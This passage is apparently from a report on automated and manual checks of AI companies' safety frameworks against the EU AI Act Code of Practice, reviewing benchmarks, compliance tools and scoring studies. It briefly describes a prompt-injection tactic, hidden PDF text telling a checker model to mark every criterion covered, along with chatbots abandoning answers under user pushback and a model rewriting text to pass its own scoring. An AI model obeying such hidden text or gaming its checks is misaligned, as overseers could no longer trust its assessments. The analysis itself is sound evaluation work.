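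The researchers tried to correct this leniency in GPT-4o by telling it to be "harsh but fair". This reduced the amount by which it overscored excerpts from an average of 0.46 points to 0.13. But the average size of its errors, whether too high or too low, grew from 0.56 to 0.64 points, so it became stricter but not more accurate. Removing the text of the relevant article from the prompt had a worse effect, lowering GPT-4o's agreement with the experts from 0.775 to 0.654. A checker should therefore include the law's wording in the prompt and not rely on what the model learned of it in training.

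AIReg-Bench tests excerpts about fictional high-risk systems, not real safety frameworks, and its five articles don't include Article 53 or 55. The researchers also told the model that invented the breaches to avoid lies or missing details in the documentation, because they wanted flaws in the described system that a careful reader could find in the text. A coverage check looks mainly for missing details, so high agreement on AIReg-Bench is weak evidence that a model would find them. Each model tested received one short excerpt with the relevant article, so the benchmark doesn't test retrieval.

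The ten models date from 2024 and 2025. Newer ones may well agree with the experts more closely, but they can't determine the correct answer when the experts disagree with each other.

### Real documents and the choice of model

*From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) used real documentation for a task closer to a coverage check. The researchers, who work for the German company Bundesdruckerei, were comparing models for use in public administration. They drew 21 questions from the Code's Transparency chapter and its Model Documentation Form, and answered them for 39 models using public websites, model cards and technical papers. They scored most answers 0 for no information, 1 for partial information and 2 for clear and verifiable information.

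One researcher did most of the manual scoring, and an automated agent scored the same sources independently. The two differed on 27.4% of the answers. The team reviewed these cases, corrected scores where necessary and wrote notes on how to handle recurring disagreements, reducing the difference to 16.2%. The researchers point out that this figure measures consistency, not accuracy, because they had revised both the notes and the manual scores along the way. To measure accuracy, they would have needed to test the final notes on documents they hadn't used to write them.

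The choice of model can also affect the result. In *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives*, Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani (2026) of Japan's AI Safety Institute had five models compare AI policy documents on 15 subjects and rate their similarity from 0 to 5. The models were given the same extracted passages and prompts, but their ratings sometimes differed widely. Three experts who rated two pairs of documents mostly agreed with one another, but the models' ratings differed from theirs by one to two points on average. A coverage check with explicit rules might do better, because checking a criterion is less vague than rating similarity.

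Semitsu and colleagues recommend combining several models or taking a majority vote. This helps when the models make different mistakes. In AIReg-Bench, however, GPT-4o and Grok 3 mini agreed with each other (0.92) far more than either agreed with the experts (0.775 and 0.730), and both scored 42.5% of the excerpts too high. If models share a bias, a vote between them will repeat it and make the result look more certain.

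### Compliance checkers already in use

Companies can already use online tools that offer to check their compliance with the AI Act. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) examined 12 of them in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*. Eight are questionnaires, two are chatbots, and two analyse technical material such as test results. Most of the tools return a risk category and a list of duties based on the user's answers about the AI system, rather than on the company's documents.

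Ten of the tools cover the Act's prohibitions and its rules on which systems count as high-risk, while seven cover Article 53 and six cover Article 55. These figures may overstate coverage, because a tool can mention an article without assessing the duties in it. The tool most like a document check compares a model's documentation with checklists drawn from the Act and lists what is missing, but it doesn't cover Article 53.

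Tao and colleagues found no explicit validation of inputs in any of the 12 tools. A user who misunderstands "biometric identification" can answer a question wrongly and get a wrong result with no warning. Before a document pipeline assesses anything, it should likewise check that the files are complete and in force and, if the criteria come from the Code, that the company has signed it.

The chatbots were sometimes inconsistent. Given the same prompt, one tool wrongly classified an AI system as prohibited when it ran on GPT-4o, but correctly classified it as high-risk when it ran on GPT-5. In another conversation, a chatbot wrongly described a system as prohibited, then changed its answer to high-risk when the user objected. The objection improved the answer, but a chatbot that changes its answers when users object could also abandon a correct one.

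Newer assistants seem steadier when challenged. Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026), in *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, asked eight assistants 110 questions about the Act. In the harder version, each question followed a long conversation, and the user replied to the first answer by suggesting that it might contain hallucinations. Most overall scores changed little, and one rose by five points, but the share of fully correct answers from GPT-5.5 with web search fell from 89.1% to 84.8%. However, the challenge was the same every time and didn't argue for a particular wrong answer, as a company disputing a gap might. In a document check, a company's objections should go to a person, who can record any change and the reason for it.

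The assistants were better at naming the right article than the right paragraph. GPT-5.5 with web search found 99.1% of the expected articles and annexes in the simpler version of the test, but 89.7% when the paragraph also had to match. Whoever writes a criterion should therefore attach the legal reference, so that the model doesn't have to supply it.

The study also gives some support for using models as judges. GPT-5.4 marked the assistants' answers against short lists of criteria, and a person who reviewed 50 of its decisions agreed with all of them. In two of the 50 cases, GPT-5.4 had reached different decisions when it repeated the marking, so agreement could have been as low as 48 out of 50. But each answer was much shorter than a safety framework and was written to address a specific question about the law.

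### Identifying the kind of gap

To fix a gap, a company needs to know what kind it is. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) sorts gaps in high-risk AI systems into 20 types. For example, a company might measure a system's accuracy without setting a minimum, or set a minimum but stop measuring once the system is in use. Both are accuracy gaps, but the company would fix the first by deciding on a minimum and the second by adding monitoring equipment.

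The program first applies fixed rules to companies' answers to compliance questionnaires. One rule flags a gap if a company keeps logs for less than the six months the Act requires. Words such as "roadmap" or "partially" in the supporting evidence can override a reassuring answer. A language model classifies only the answers that the rules can't settle, and a final step checks whether the company's other answers contradict any of the gaps found.

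The program was tested on 41 answers about nine AI systems, which contained 37 gaps. It identified the type of gap with an F1 score of 0.831, compared with 0.533 for GPT-4o given a few examples. Both had perfect scores for identifying the broader area, such as accuracy or logging. One company wrote that it tracked a performance measure but calculated it only offline. In this answer, the program recognised that laboratory tests may not reflect real use, but missed the lack of monitoring after release.

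In preliminary tests, the final step reduced the false positive rate from 69% to 12%. A more aggressive version, however, lowered recall from 100% to 71% because it also removed real gaps. A document check could do the same if it dismisses a gap whenever another passage mentions the subject.

With 37 gaps, a few different answers would change the scores noticeably. Driouich and colleagues also used real questionnaires to develop their gap types and don't report keeping the test answers separate. Their results concern questionnaires on high-risk systems, so the program would need new gap types and new tests before anyone used it on safety frameworks.

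The general approach would carry over well, though. A gap in a framework might be a missing passage, a missing element, a weak verb or an exception that removes most of the promise. Fixed rules could check the numbers without a language model. For example, a program could flag a framework that provides for a review every 18 months, because the Code's limit is 12.

### Why good documents produce more false alarms

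A checker's precision depends partly on the document it reads. Imagine a program with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Sensitivity is another name for recall, so the program flags 90% of real gaps. Specificity is the share of criteria without a gap that it correctly leaves unflagged. Here is what happens when it checks 100 criteria in a weak framework and in a strong one:

| | Weak framework | Strong framework |
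|---|---|---|
| Real gaps | 40 | 10 |
| Real gaps flagged | 36 | 9 |
| Real gaps missed | 4 | 1 |
| False flags | 6 | 9 |
| Precision | 36 / 42 ≈ 86% | 9 / 18 = 50% |

The program is equally good in both columns. The strong framework simply has more criteria without a gap, 90 instead of 60, and the program wrongly flags a tenth of them. If *p* is the share of criteria with a real gap:

precision = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

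Published precision figures also depend on how common gaps are in the test documents. The GDPR program that Amaral and colleagues built had a precision of 93% on policies where about 30% of the checks should have revealed a gap, counting each of the 23 criteria once per policy. With the same sensitivity and specificity, its precision would be about 77% if only 10% of the checks involved a real gap. It might be even lower in practice, since the gaps in a careful document are probably subtler. Researchers should therefore report sensitivity and specificity separately, and test a checker on documents about as complete as those it will be used on.

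A person should read every flag before anyone publishes it, because otherwise half of the omissions reported for the strong framework would be false. But reading the flags doesn't find the gaps that the program wrongly marked as covered. These account for four of the 58 answers marked as covered for the weak framework and one of the 82 for the strong framework.

A random sample of 20 covered answers would have an 83% chance of including at least one of the four gaps in the weak framework. For the strong framework, the chance of including the single missed gap is only 24%, so a reviewer who finds no errors in that sample has learned little. It would be safer to read all the covered answers on the most serious subjects, such as the security of model weights, and sample the rest. Each answer comes with its quotation, so this takes much less time than reading the documents from the beginning.

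### Writing to the checker

These calculations assume that nobody wrote the document with the checker in mind. Once companies know how a checker scores, they can write documents that score well. Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault built this into their program to correct texts. If a text scores 0.80 or less out of 1, the language model receives it with an explanation of the low score and rewrites it. The program then scores the new version and can repeat the process, up to three rewrites in total. The case goes to a person only if the recorded score is still too low. The same model does the scoring and the rewriting, so it revises the text to fit its own scoring.

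Suppose a framework contains the sentence "We take external testing seriously." A checker marks the criterion on external evaluation as absent. The company asks a language model to fix the problem, and the model changes the sentence to "Independent evaluators will have at least twenty business days with every new model before release." The framework now covers the criterion, and the checker can accurately quote the new sentence as evidence, even if the company hasn't contacted any evaluators.

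Some rewriting is legitimate. A company may already give evaluators twenty days but have forgotten to mention it, in which case the new sentence makes the framework more accurate. The checker can't distinguish this company from the first one because their texts are identical.

Marino and colleagues warn that developers could manipulate their documentation to get a better assessment. Tao and colleagues describe simpler tactics, such as leaving out facts, choosing ambiguous descriptions or asking a chatbot repeatedly until it gives a favourable answer. They also mention prompt manipulation. In a document check, this could be hidden text in a PDF that instructs the model to mark every criterion as covered. Comparing the extracted text with the visible pages would expose the hidden text.

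Keeping the criteria secret would make them harder to game, but companies could no longer correct unintentional omissions or challenge a bad criterion. Secrecy would also achieve little here, since anyone can read the Code the criteria are based on. If the criteria are public, scores will probably rise over time, and a higher average won't show whether companies have improved their safety measures or only their wording. A company that invents a commitment does take some risk, at least under California's SB 53.

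## What readings of published documents have found

Researchers have assessed most of the published safety frameworks, and many system cards, against lists of criteria. The lists differ between studies, so the results can look contradictory. For example, xAI is among the leaders in one study and gets an F in another.

### Twelve frameworks against the standards of nuclear power

The most detailed reading is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. They scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria and published each score with their reasoning, the relevant quotations and suggestions for improvement, over 100,000 words in all. Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two more reviewed the scores for consistency between companies.

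The criteria come from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and they are deliberately demanding. One asks whether a framework states the most risk the company is willing to accept in each area, perhaps as a number of deaths or a sum of economic damage. Scores run from 0% for a criterion that the framework doesn't mention, through 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%, to 100% for an exemplary treatment. The researchers weighted the criteria by importance within four dimensions, and each dimension counts for a quarter of the total. For Anthropic:

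overall score = (26 + 21 + 41 + 49) / 4 ≈ 34%

| Company | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
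| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best provisions combined | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

A framework that covers every item vaguely can score the same as one that covers a few thoroughly and omits the rest, so Anthropic's 34% doesn't mean that its framework contains a third of the items on the list. The ranking depends on giving the four dimensions equal weight. Without the governance dimension, OpenAI would lead Anthropic by 33% to 29%, and Meta and Google DeepMind would overtake G42, whose framework SaferAI helped to write.

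The last row combines the highest score any company achieved on each criterion. Stelling and colleagues conclude that a company could reach three times the median just by adopting its peers' best provisions. That estimate may be slightly high, since taking the highest of twelve scores also picks out any that the reviewers set too high. Also, 16 of the 65 best scores come from companies outside the five leading developers. The researchers point out that these companies may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

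None of these figures measures compliance with the AI Act. For example, seven of the twelve companies score 0% on internal audit, but the Code gives tasks to internal auditors only if a company has them. Stelling and colleagues also want companies to express acceptable risk by combining probability and severity, whereas the Code lets each signatory define it through its own tiers. They note that their criteria resemble some of the Code's provisions and suggest that later work could align the two.

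The scores are also dated, because Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have since replaced the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues read. Microsoft's score of 90% for describing its governance was based partly on reviews every six months, which are now annual.

### What the frameworks contain and omit

The frameworks do best at explaining how a company decides whether to develop or release a model, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50%. Descriptions of security vary much more. Amazon's framework, which scores 74%, spends nearly three pages on security and names the company's encryption standards. xAI's scores 0% because it states only that its security standards are appropriate.

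Hardly any framework provides for finding risks that nobody has listed yet. Nine companies score 0% on this and the other three score 10%, although an early version of OpenAI's framework included a workstream for it. No company scores above 22% on defining how much risk it will accept, because the frameworks use words such as "severe" instead of conditions that an outsider could test.

Safeguards against loss of control are weaker still, with a median of 6%. Here the companies mostly describe research they intend to do. That may be honest, since effective safeguards remain an open research problem, but it gives outsiders little to assess. No company promises to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

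### "May" and other ways to keep options open

Four companies, including OpenAI and xAI, share the top score of 50% on the criterion for pausing development. OpenAI commits to halting development if a model reaches its highest capability threshold. xAI writes that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are serious enough. Stelling and colleagues call xAI's wording heavily hedged, and their rules mark down discretionary language, but OpenAI lost marks too because it didn't cover the withdrawal of models already in use. Despite the equal scores, the difference in wording matters legally, because OpenAI could break its commitment, while it is hard to see how xAI could break a statement about what it "may" do.

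A framework can also leave a company discretion without using the word "may". Meta's framework required a pause only if a model would "uniquely" enable a threat, so the requirement could lapse once a competitor released a similar model. Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same capabilities without equivalent protection, though it promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Google DeepMind put off defining many of its safeguards until the risks appear.

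The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes a reasonable case for this flexibility. It argues that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. The objection is that when companies measure themselves against each other, one company's lower standard gives the rest an excuse to lower theirs. The wording also affects what a regulator can enforce, and the fines under California's SB 53 give a developer's lawyers a reason to prefer "may" to "will".

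Stelling and colleagues conclude that the current frameworks work better for companies' internal learning than for holding companies to account, but they don't settle which side is right.

They also warn that they measured only whether commitments are present, not their quality. A company can score well for defining capability thresholds that are too high to catch a dangerous model before release, or for promising an outside audit even if the auditors it hires lack the expertise. The scoring also assumes that companies keep their commitments, although xAI, for instance, released Grok 4 without a model card after committing to share its evaluation results. A company that does more than it writes down will score too low.

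### Setting the documents beside the Code by hand

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, compared eight companies' documents with the Code. Its staff manually compiled a table with the text of each measure in one column and prose summaries of what the companies' documents contain in the columns beside it. They did not assign scores.

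For Measures 5.1, 6.1 and 6.2, on safeguards and security, the Future of Life Institute found relevant text from five companies and no public framework from the three Chinese companies. Anthropic's policy listed many types of protection, but as high-level outcomes without measurable steps. OpenAI gave only illustrative examples of safeguards. Google DeepMind referred to security levels from the research organisation RAND without specifying the measures for each, because it expected them to change. xAI did not connect its safeguards to its own risk thresholds.

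A reader can quickly check a summary like this against the measure next to it. But the mapping includes no verdict on each measure, so omissions are hard to interpret. Measure 6.1 requires a security goal that specifies which attackers the company aims to keep out. According to the entry for Anthropic, its policy does this. The entries for Meta and xAI don't mention attackers, which could mean that their frameworks name none or that the summary's writer left them out.

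The mapping also mixes standing commitments with reports on single models. The entry notes that OpenAI's framework contains only examples, then lists the safeguards OpenAI used for GPT-5. For outside evaluation, Future of Life Institute (2025) used a separate sheet with a column for each model, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. This layout suits tests of single models better.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is the successor to these sheets. It covers nine companies, uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, and compares frameworks with the Code and with state laws from California, New York and Illinois. Seven experts graded the companies. On safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. The institute found that the newest frameworks are fuller than earlier ones but sometimes lack numerical thresholds,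 independent audits and clear rules on who decides.

Meta's second framework sets numerical benchmarks for classifying cyber risk, but for chemical and biological risks it discloses no thresholds and commits only to a combination of evaluations. xAI gives numerical thresholds for biological and chemical risks but doesn't tie any particular safeguard to them.

The grades are harder to check than SaferAI's scores because each expert chose how to weight the evidence and the individual grades are confidential. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D− for safety frameworks, although neither has published one, while Mistral, the only European company in the index, received an F. The institute says the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflect China's regulations. Mistral's F can show only that it has published no framework, since it may have an unpublished one.

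The index's findings also depend on which documents it covers. For OpenAI, its tables on thresholds and safeguards cite only the Preparedness Framework of April 2025. OpenAI had published a second framework, written for the Code and for California law, six days before the institute stopped collecting evidence. The tables also use an xAI framework that the company had already replaced.

### Scoring system cards for six cents each

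Frameworks are few enough for people to read, but there are far more system cards and other model documents. Mamirov and colleagues automated the reading for their AI Transparency Atlas of December 2025. For each item on a list, their program generates search queries and collects passages from system cards, technical reports, blog posts and code repositories. Three language models then each label the information "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent", and the majority label is used. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3.

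The list has eight sections. Mamirov and colleagues count 23 subsections, though their table of weights has 36 entries:

| Section | Share of the score | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluation | 25% | Deception, hallucinations, resistance to jailbreaks |
| Critical risk | 20% | Chemical and biological threats, cyber risk, child safety |
| Model details | 15% | Architecture, version |
| Model data | 15% | Training data and how the company processed it |
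| Intended use | 10% | Uses and users, uses to avoid |
| Inputs and outputs | 6% | Types of input, length limits |
| Implementation and sustainability | 5% | Hardware, energy use |
| Risk mitigations | 4% | Safeguards |

xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most providers were below 60%. The weakest subject was deceptive behaviour, where the 50 models lost 148 points between them. It is worth four points per model, so they could have lost at most 200:

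share of points lost = 148 / (50 × 4) = 74%

Hallucinations came next with 124 points lost (62%), followed by child safety with 116 (58%). These totals partly reflect the weights. Results of red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, are worth only one point, so the 50 models could lose at most 50 points on them. Mamirov and colleagues also don't state how much credit "mentioned" earns, so readers can't tell how many models had no information on deception.

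A separate review of 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, found a similar pattern. More than 90% of the cards described the model's architecture, computing needs and test metrics. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation, often superficially, and only about 20% covered interpretability, the study of how a model works internally.

The high score for xAI is consistent with SaferAI's 16% because the Atlas measures how much a company has disclosed about its models, while SaferAI measures what the company commits to do with every model it covers. A detailed system card raises only the Atlas score.

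Like SaferAI's scores, the Atlas percentages aren't compliance rates, although Mamirov and colleagues use the word "compliance" for them. They based the Atlas's list partly on Annex IV of the AI Act, which sets out the documentation for high-risk AI systems. General-purpose models fall under Annex XI, which requires the model's licence, among other things, and the Atlas has no entry for the licence. Mamirov and colleagues also report no comparison with human scoring, so it's unknown how often "absent" means only that the search missed the right page.

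Their other reference point was the May 2024 edition of Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which used information that developers supplied. This approach can uncover facts that a web search would miss, but it depends on developers cooperating and on what they report about themselves. Mamirov and colleagues chose public sources because those are the sources that customers and outside auditors can use. A company that answers researchers' questions but publishes little could therefore do well in Stanford's index and badly in the Atlas.

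### OpenAI's account of its own alignment

A provider can compare its work with the Code using all of its internal documents. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) came out on 31 July, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect. In it, OpenAI writes that it has strengthened its approach to safety, security and transparency "in line with the EU framework". The document doesn't go through the Code's measures or cite a passage for each one. OpenAI supports its statement mainly by referring to other work, such as its system cards, network of outside testers and two frameworks.

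The one that matters most for the Code is OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI describes as the public summary of its Safety and Security Framework. The older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, according to OpenAI (2026), and the newer document applies the relevant parts to specific legal duties. Several of its headings on security match the Code's almost word for word. It still has no table linking passages to measures, so the reader has to do the matching:

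| Subject in the Code | What the public summary contains | What it doesn't contain |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tiers | Three tiers each for cyber offence, CBRN threats and loss of control | Any tier for harmful manipulation, or an estimate of when models will reach the next tier |
| Security | Encryption, multi-party approval, access limits, screening of staff | The attackers that the security should withstand |
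| Outside evaluation | A statement that OpenAI "may" seek input from external experts | A commitment to outside evaluation, or a length of access |
| Responsibility for risk | Oversight by the board of OpenAI Ireland | Who manages the risks from day to day (it refers to the Preparedness Framework for more detail) |
| Serious incidents | Steps from detection to external reporting | The reporting deadlines, which a framework needn't repeat |
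| Revisions | A yearly assessment, and a public changelog within 30 days of a material update | No obvious omission |

The gap on manipulation stands out because this is one of the four risks that every signatory must cover. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may suit these risks better than testing beforehand. According to the Future of Life Institute's index, Anthropic also calls its work on manipulation exploratory but has written two tiers for it. OpenAI may also have written tiers in the full version that the AI Office receives, so a checker with only the summary should record them as "not visible".

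OpenAI's outside evaluation may be better in practice than its wording suggests. In its July account, OpenAI reports bringing outside experts into its testing and working with government institutes in the US and the UK. The Future of Life Institute called its external testing strong. But these are reports of past work, so they don't meet a criterion that requires a commitment.

The two frameworks also define severe harm differently. The Preparedness Framework refers to thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The newer framework includes any incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. OpenAI acknowledges that the definitions may differ and says the Preparedness Framework doesn't follow particular legal thresholds. A checker who read only the Preparedness Framework would conclude that OpenAI's policies ignore harms that the newer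 framework covers.

### Which parts of the Code outsiders can check

Taken together, these readings give a rough picture of how well public documents cover the Safety and Security chapter:

| Part of the chapter | Public coverage | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the main risks | Good, but thinner on manipulation | Most frameworks already covered chemical, biological and cyber risks |
| Capability tiers | Good in words, poor in numbers | Companies describe what a model could do but seldom which test result would show it |
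| Release decisions | Good on the procedure | Executives often keep wide discretion over the outcome |
| Finding further risks | Poor | Frameworks start from fixed lists |
| Justifying the level of acceptable risk | Poor | Key terms have no testable meaning |
| Safeguards against loss of control | Poor | Companies mostly describe research plans |
| Commitments to outside evaluation | Poor | The wording is often optional |
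| Whether one model's risks were acceptable | Outsiders can't judge | The full reasoning is in the Model Report |
| Whether security meets its goal | Outsiders can't judge | Test results and detailed designs are confidential |
| Whether incident reports are complete | Outsiders can't judge | The reports go to the AI Office |

The evidence is clearest for companies that have published a framework. "Poor" describes the published text, and the full versions that signatories give to the AI Office may be better. Some secrecy is justified, because publishing details of how a company protects its model weights would help anyone planning to steal them.

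These studies cover the Code's other two chapters much less thoroughly. None of them scored copyright policies. The Atlas overlaps with the Transparency chapter on subjects such as architecture and training data, but much of the documentation under that chapter isn't public, so the Atlas's search program wouldn't find it. OpenAI's *EU AI Act* help page, for example, directs customers, including companies that build on its models, to a form for requesting model documentation.

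## What comparisons of statements with conduct have found

A researcher looking for a declared-practice gap needs a record of what a company did as well as what it wrote. Privacy researchers have made such records for thousands of phone apps, because anyone can install an app and log the data it sends. Outsiders can't record an AI company's safety testing in the same way. The evidence on AI consists of one large scoring of companies' public statements, a few disputed cases and some failures that companies disclosed.

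### What Android apps send

PoliCheck is a program that compares an Android app's privacy policy with the data the app sends. Andow, Mahmud and colleagues ran it on 13,796 apps in *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2020). They divided each app's conduct into data flows, each consisting of one type of data going to one recipient. An app that sends a phone's location to its developer and to an advertiser has two flows.

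The data flows come from AppCensus, a service that runs apps and records what they transmit. Each recording includes the internet address that received the data, and PoliCheck looks up the company behind that address in a list of known advertisers and analytics firms. Another program extracts the policy's statements about who collects which data, including denials of collection.

PoliCheck then matches specific terms with general ones using two hierarchies, one for data and one for recipients. The IMEI, a phone's permanent identification number, is a device identifier. TapJoy is an advertiser, and advertisers are third parties. A sentence about sharing device identifiers with advertisers therefore covers an app that sends the IMEI to TapJoy.

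Comparing a statement about data collection with what an app does requires checking who receives the data as well as what type of data it is. The developer of one game with over 10 million downloads listed the identifiers that "we collect", but the app also sent identifiers to two advertising companies that the passage didn't mention. A program that checked only the type of data would have missed this. Andow and colleagues estimate that a check that ignored recipients would wrongly clear up to 38.4% of the apps.

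PoliCheck gives each flow one of five labels:

| Label | What the policy contains | Example | Flows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | The exact data and recipient | Dr. Panda Town sends an advertising identifier to Unity, and the policy names both | 223 (0.5%) |
| Vague | Only broader terms | Elite Killer: SWAT sends an advertising identifier to TapJoy, and the policy mentions "a device identifier" and "the advertiser" | 25,578 (56.1%) |
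| Omitted | Nothing that covers the flow | Flash Emoji Keyboard sends phone numbers to an advertising company, and the policy covers only the developer's own collection | 14,409 (31.6%) |
| Incorrect | A denial | Furby BOOM! sends the IMEI to Unity, and the policy denies sending the device ID to anyone | 1,930 (4.2%) |
| Ambiguous | Statements that contradict each other | Flip Diving sends an advertising identifier to an advertiser, and the policy both allows and denies such sharing | 3,463 (7.6%) |

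Andow and colleagues count a data flow as consistent with the policy whether the policy discloses it clearly or vaguely. This is generous, since for 40.4% of the flows to outside companies the policy describes the recipient only as a "third party". If they had required the policy to name the exact data and recipient, 99.5% of all flows would have failed.

Even under the generous rule, up to 42.4% of the apps had at least one omitted or incorrect disclosure. Most of these mismatches were omissions. Only 719 apps (5.2%) sent data that their policies said they didn't send or share.

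The "up to" matters because PoliCheck sometimes misses a disclosure. When the researchers checked 153 flows by hand, PoliCheck had labelled 139 correctly (90.8%), but only 18 of the 25 omissions it reported were real. In the other seven cases, it had usually failed to combine information from several sentences or sections. *POLIGRAPH* (Cui, Trimananda and colleagues, 2022) later found that the program PoliCheck uses to read policies detected only about 30% of the statements about data collection. The paper's own tool detected about 70%, and it identified more clear disclosures for some sensitive data. The PoliCheck paper's summary table also gives lower counts than its text, and those counts would put the share of apps at no more than 39.5%.

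The sample excludes 23,488 apps for which AppCensus reported no data flows, so the figure doesn't describe Android apps in general. The recordings can also miss data that an app sends only in situations AppCensus didn't test. But when AppCensus recorded a transmission, the app almost certainly made it. Most of the uncertainty is about the policy, which anyone can reread.

A mismatch doesn't show that a developer meant to mislead anyone. Developers often build apps with other companies' code, which may send data to those companies. Andow and colleagues leave open whether developers know what this code collects or that they are responsible for disclosing it.

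### How counting more policies changed the result

In *OVRSEEN*, Trimananda, Le and colleagues (2021) applied an improved version of PoliCheck to virtual-reality apps for the Quest 2, a headset made by Oculus, which Facebook owned. They found a way to decrypt the apps' traffic, then recorded it while using each of 140 popular apps for seven minutes. They identified 1,135 data flows, some carrying data that phones don't normally produce, such as the size of a player's room.

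They classified 776 of the flows (68%) as inconsistent with the apps' policies. Nearly all of these were omissions, and 38 of the apps had no privacy policy at all. The researchers then repeated the comparison with two more documents, the policies of Oculus and of Unity, whose game engine most of the apps used:

| Policies counted | Consistent flows | Inconsistent flows |
|---|---|---|
| The app's own policy and any others it links to | 359 (32%) | 776 (68%) |
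| The same, plus the Oculus and Unity policies | 841 (74%) | 294 (26%) |

The apps sent the same data in both rows. Which row is fairer depends on what a player can reasonably be expected to read. Quest users have to deal with Oculus anyway, so it makes some sense to count its policy. But the app developers usually didn't refer to Unity's policy, and a player who has never heard of Unity has no reason to look for it. Anyone who compares an AI company's conduct with its commitments also has to choose which documents to count when the commitments are spread over two frameworks.

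The researchers also checked the program's results by hand for the apps that had policies. Its precision for inconsistent flows was 77%, so nearly a quarter of the mismatches it reported were false alarms. Its recall was 94%.

### Logs and labels

Two studies from 2026 show how much a result depends on what researchers accept as conduct. Chen, Ahir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Privacy Policies Match with the Logs?*, examined the logs that a phone keeps while an app is running, which developers use to find faults. One tester used each of 1,000 Android apps for 15 minutes. The logs contained personal or device information for 607 of the apps, and for 603 of these the policy didn't disclose that the app logged it. (The abstract gives the share of leaking apps as 67.6%, but the counts in the results give 60.7%.)

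Only four apps had logs that contained such information and a policy that covered it. Chen and colleagues report that 0.4% of apps were consistent, but that figure makes the problem look worse than it is, because 393 of the 1,000 apps leaked nothing and so had nothing to disclose. The test was also strict, since a developer who disclosed collecting location data but never mentioned logs would have failed it. In 551 apps, the logs included the phone's manufacturer or model, which the researchers acknowledge may not always be a privacy leak. A log entry also doesn't show that the information left the phone.

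Khatun and Bello (2026), in *Disclosure Divergence*, compared apps' privacy policies with their Data Safety labels, the summaries that developers must fill in for Google Play. Across 6,051 apps, the label and the policy disagreed on 33% of disclosures about collecting data and 31% of those about sharing it. Over 90% of apps had at least one disagreement. Usually the label left out something that was in the policy. This may be partly because developers mention companies that process data for them only in the policy.

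This study compares two declarations by the same developer without observing what the app does. If the policy mentions location sharing and the label doesn't, users get inconsistent information, but the comparison can't show which document is correct. Agreement wouldn't show that both are correct, because a developer who misunderstands what the app does will probably make the same mistake in both. Comparing an AI company's safety framework with its system card has the same limitation, since the company writes both.

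### Scoring the White House commitments

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have their models tested internally and externally, protect model weights, reward people who report flaws, and publish information about their models' capabilities and limits. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) divides these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores all 16 companies on them.

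OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple scored lowest with 13.3%, and the average was about 53%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero and none got full marks. The average for this commitment is 17% in the paper's abstract but 22.9% in its results. The 22.9% figure can't be right, because the five companies that scored above zero got at most two of the three points each, which limits the average to 20.8%. The next weakest area was third-party reporting, where the average was 34.4% and eight companies scored zero.

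A company got a point only if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator required. A zero could mean that the company had done nothing, had done something without publishing it, or had published it where the researchers didn't find it. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish information, so a company could have kept the other seven in full and still scored zero on them.

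How strongly a score of zero indicates inaction depends on whether the company had a reason to keep quiet. Companies have good reason to keep security details private, so silence about protecting model weights is weak evidence of inaction. But a reward for reporting flaws works only if people know about it, and, as Wang and colleagues point out, companies have every incentive to advertise one. A zero for third-party reporting is therefore much stronger evidence.

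High scores need the same care. Companies scored highest on watermarking and other ways of marking AI-generated images and sound, with an average of 92.2%. Half of them got full scores because they didn't make models that produce images or sound, but the other half still averaged 83.9%. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with them. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

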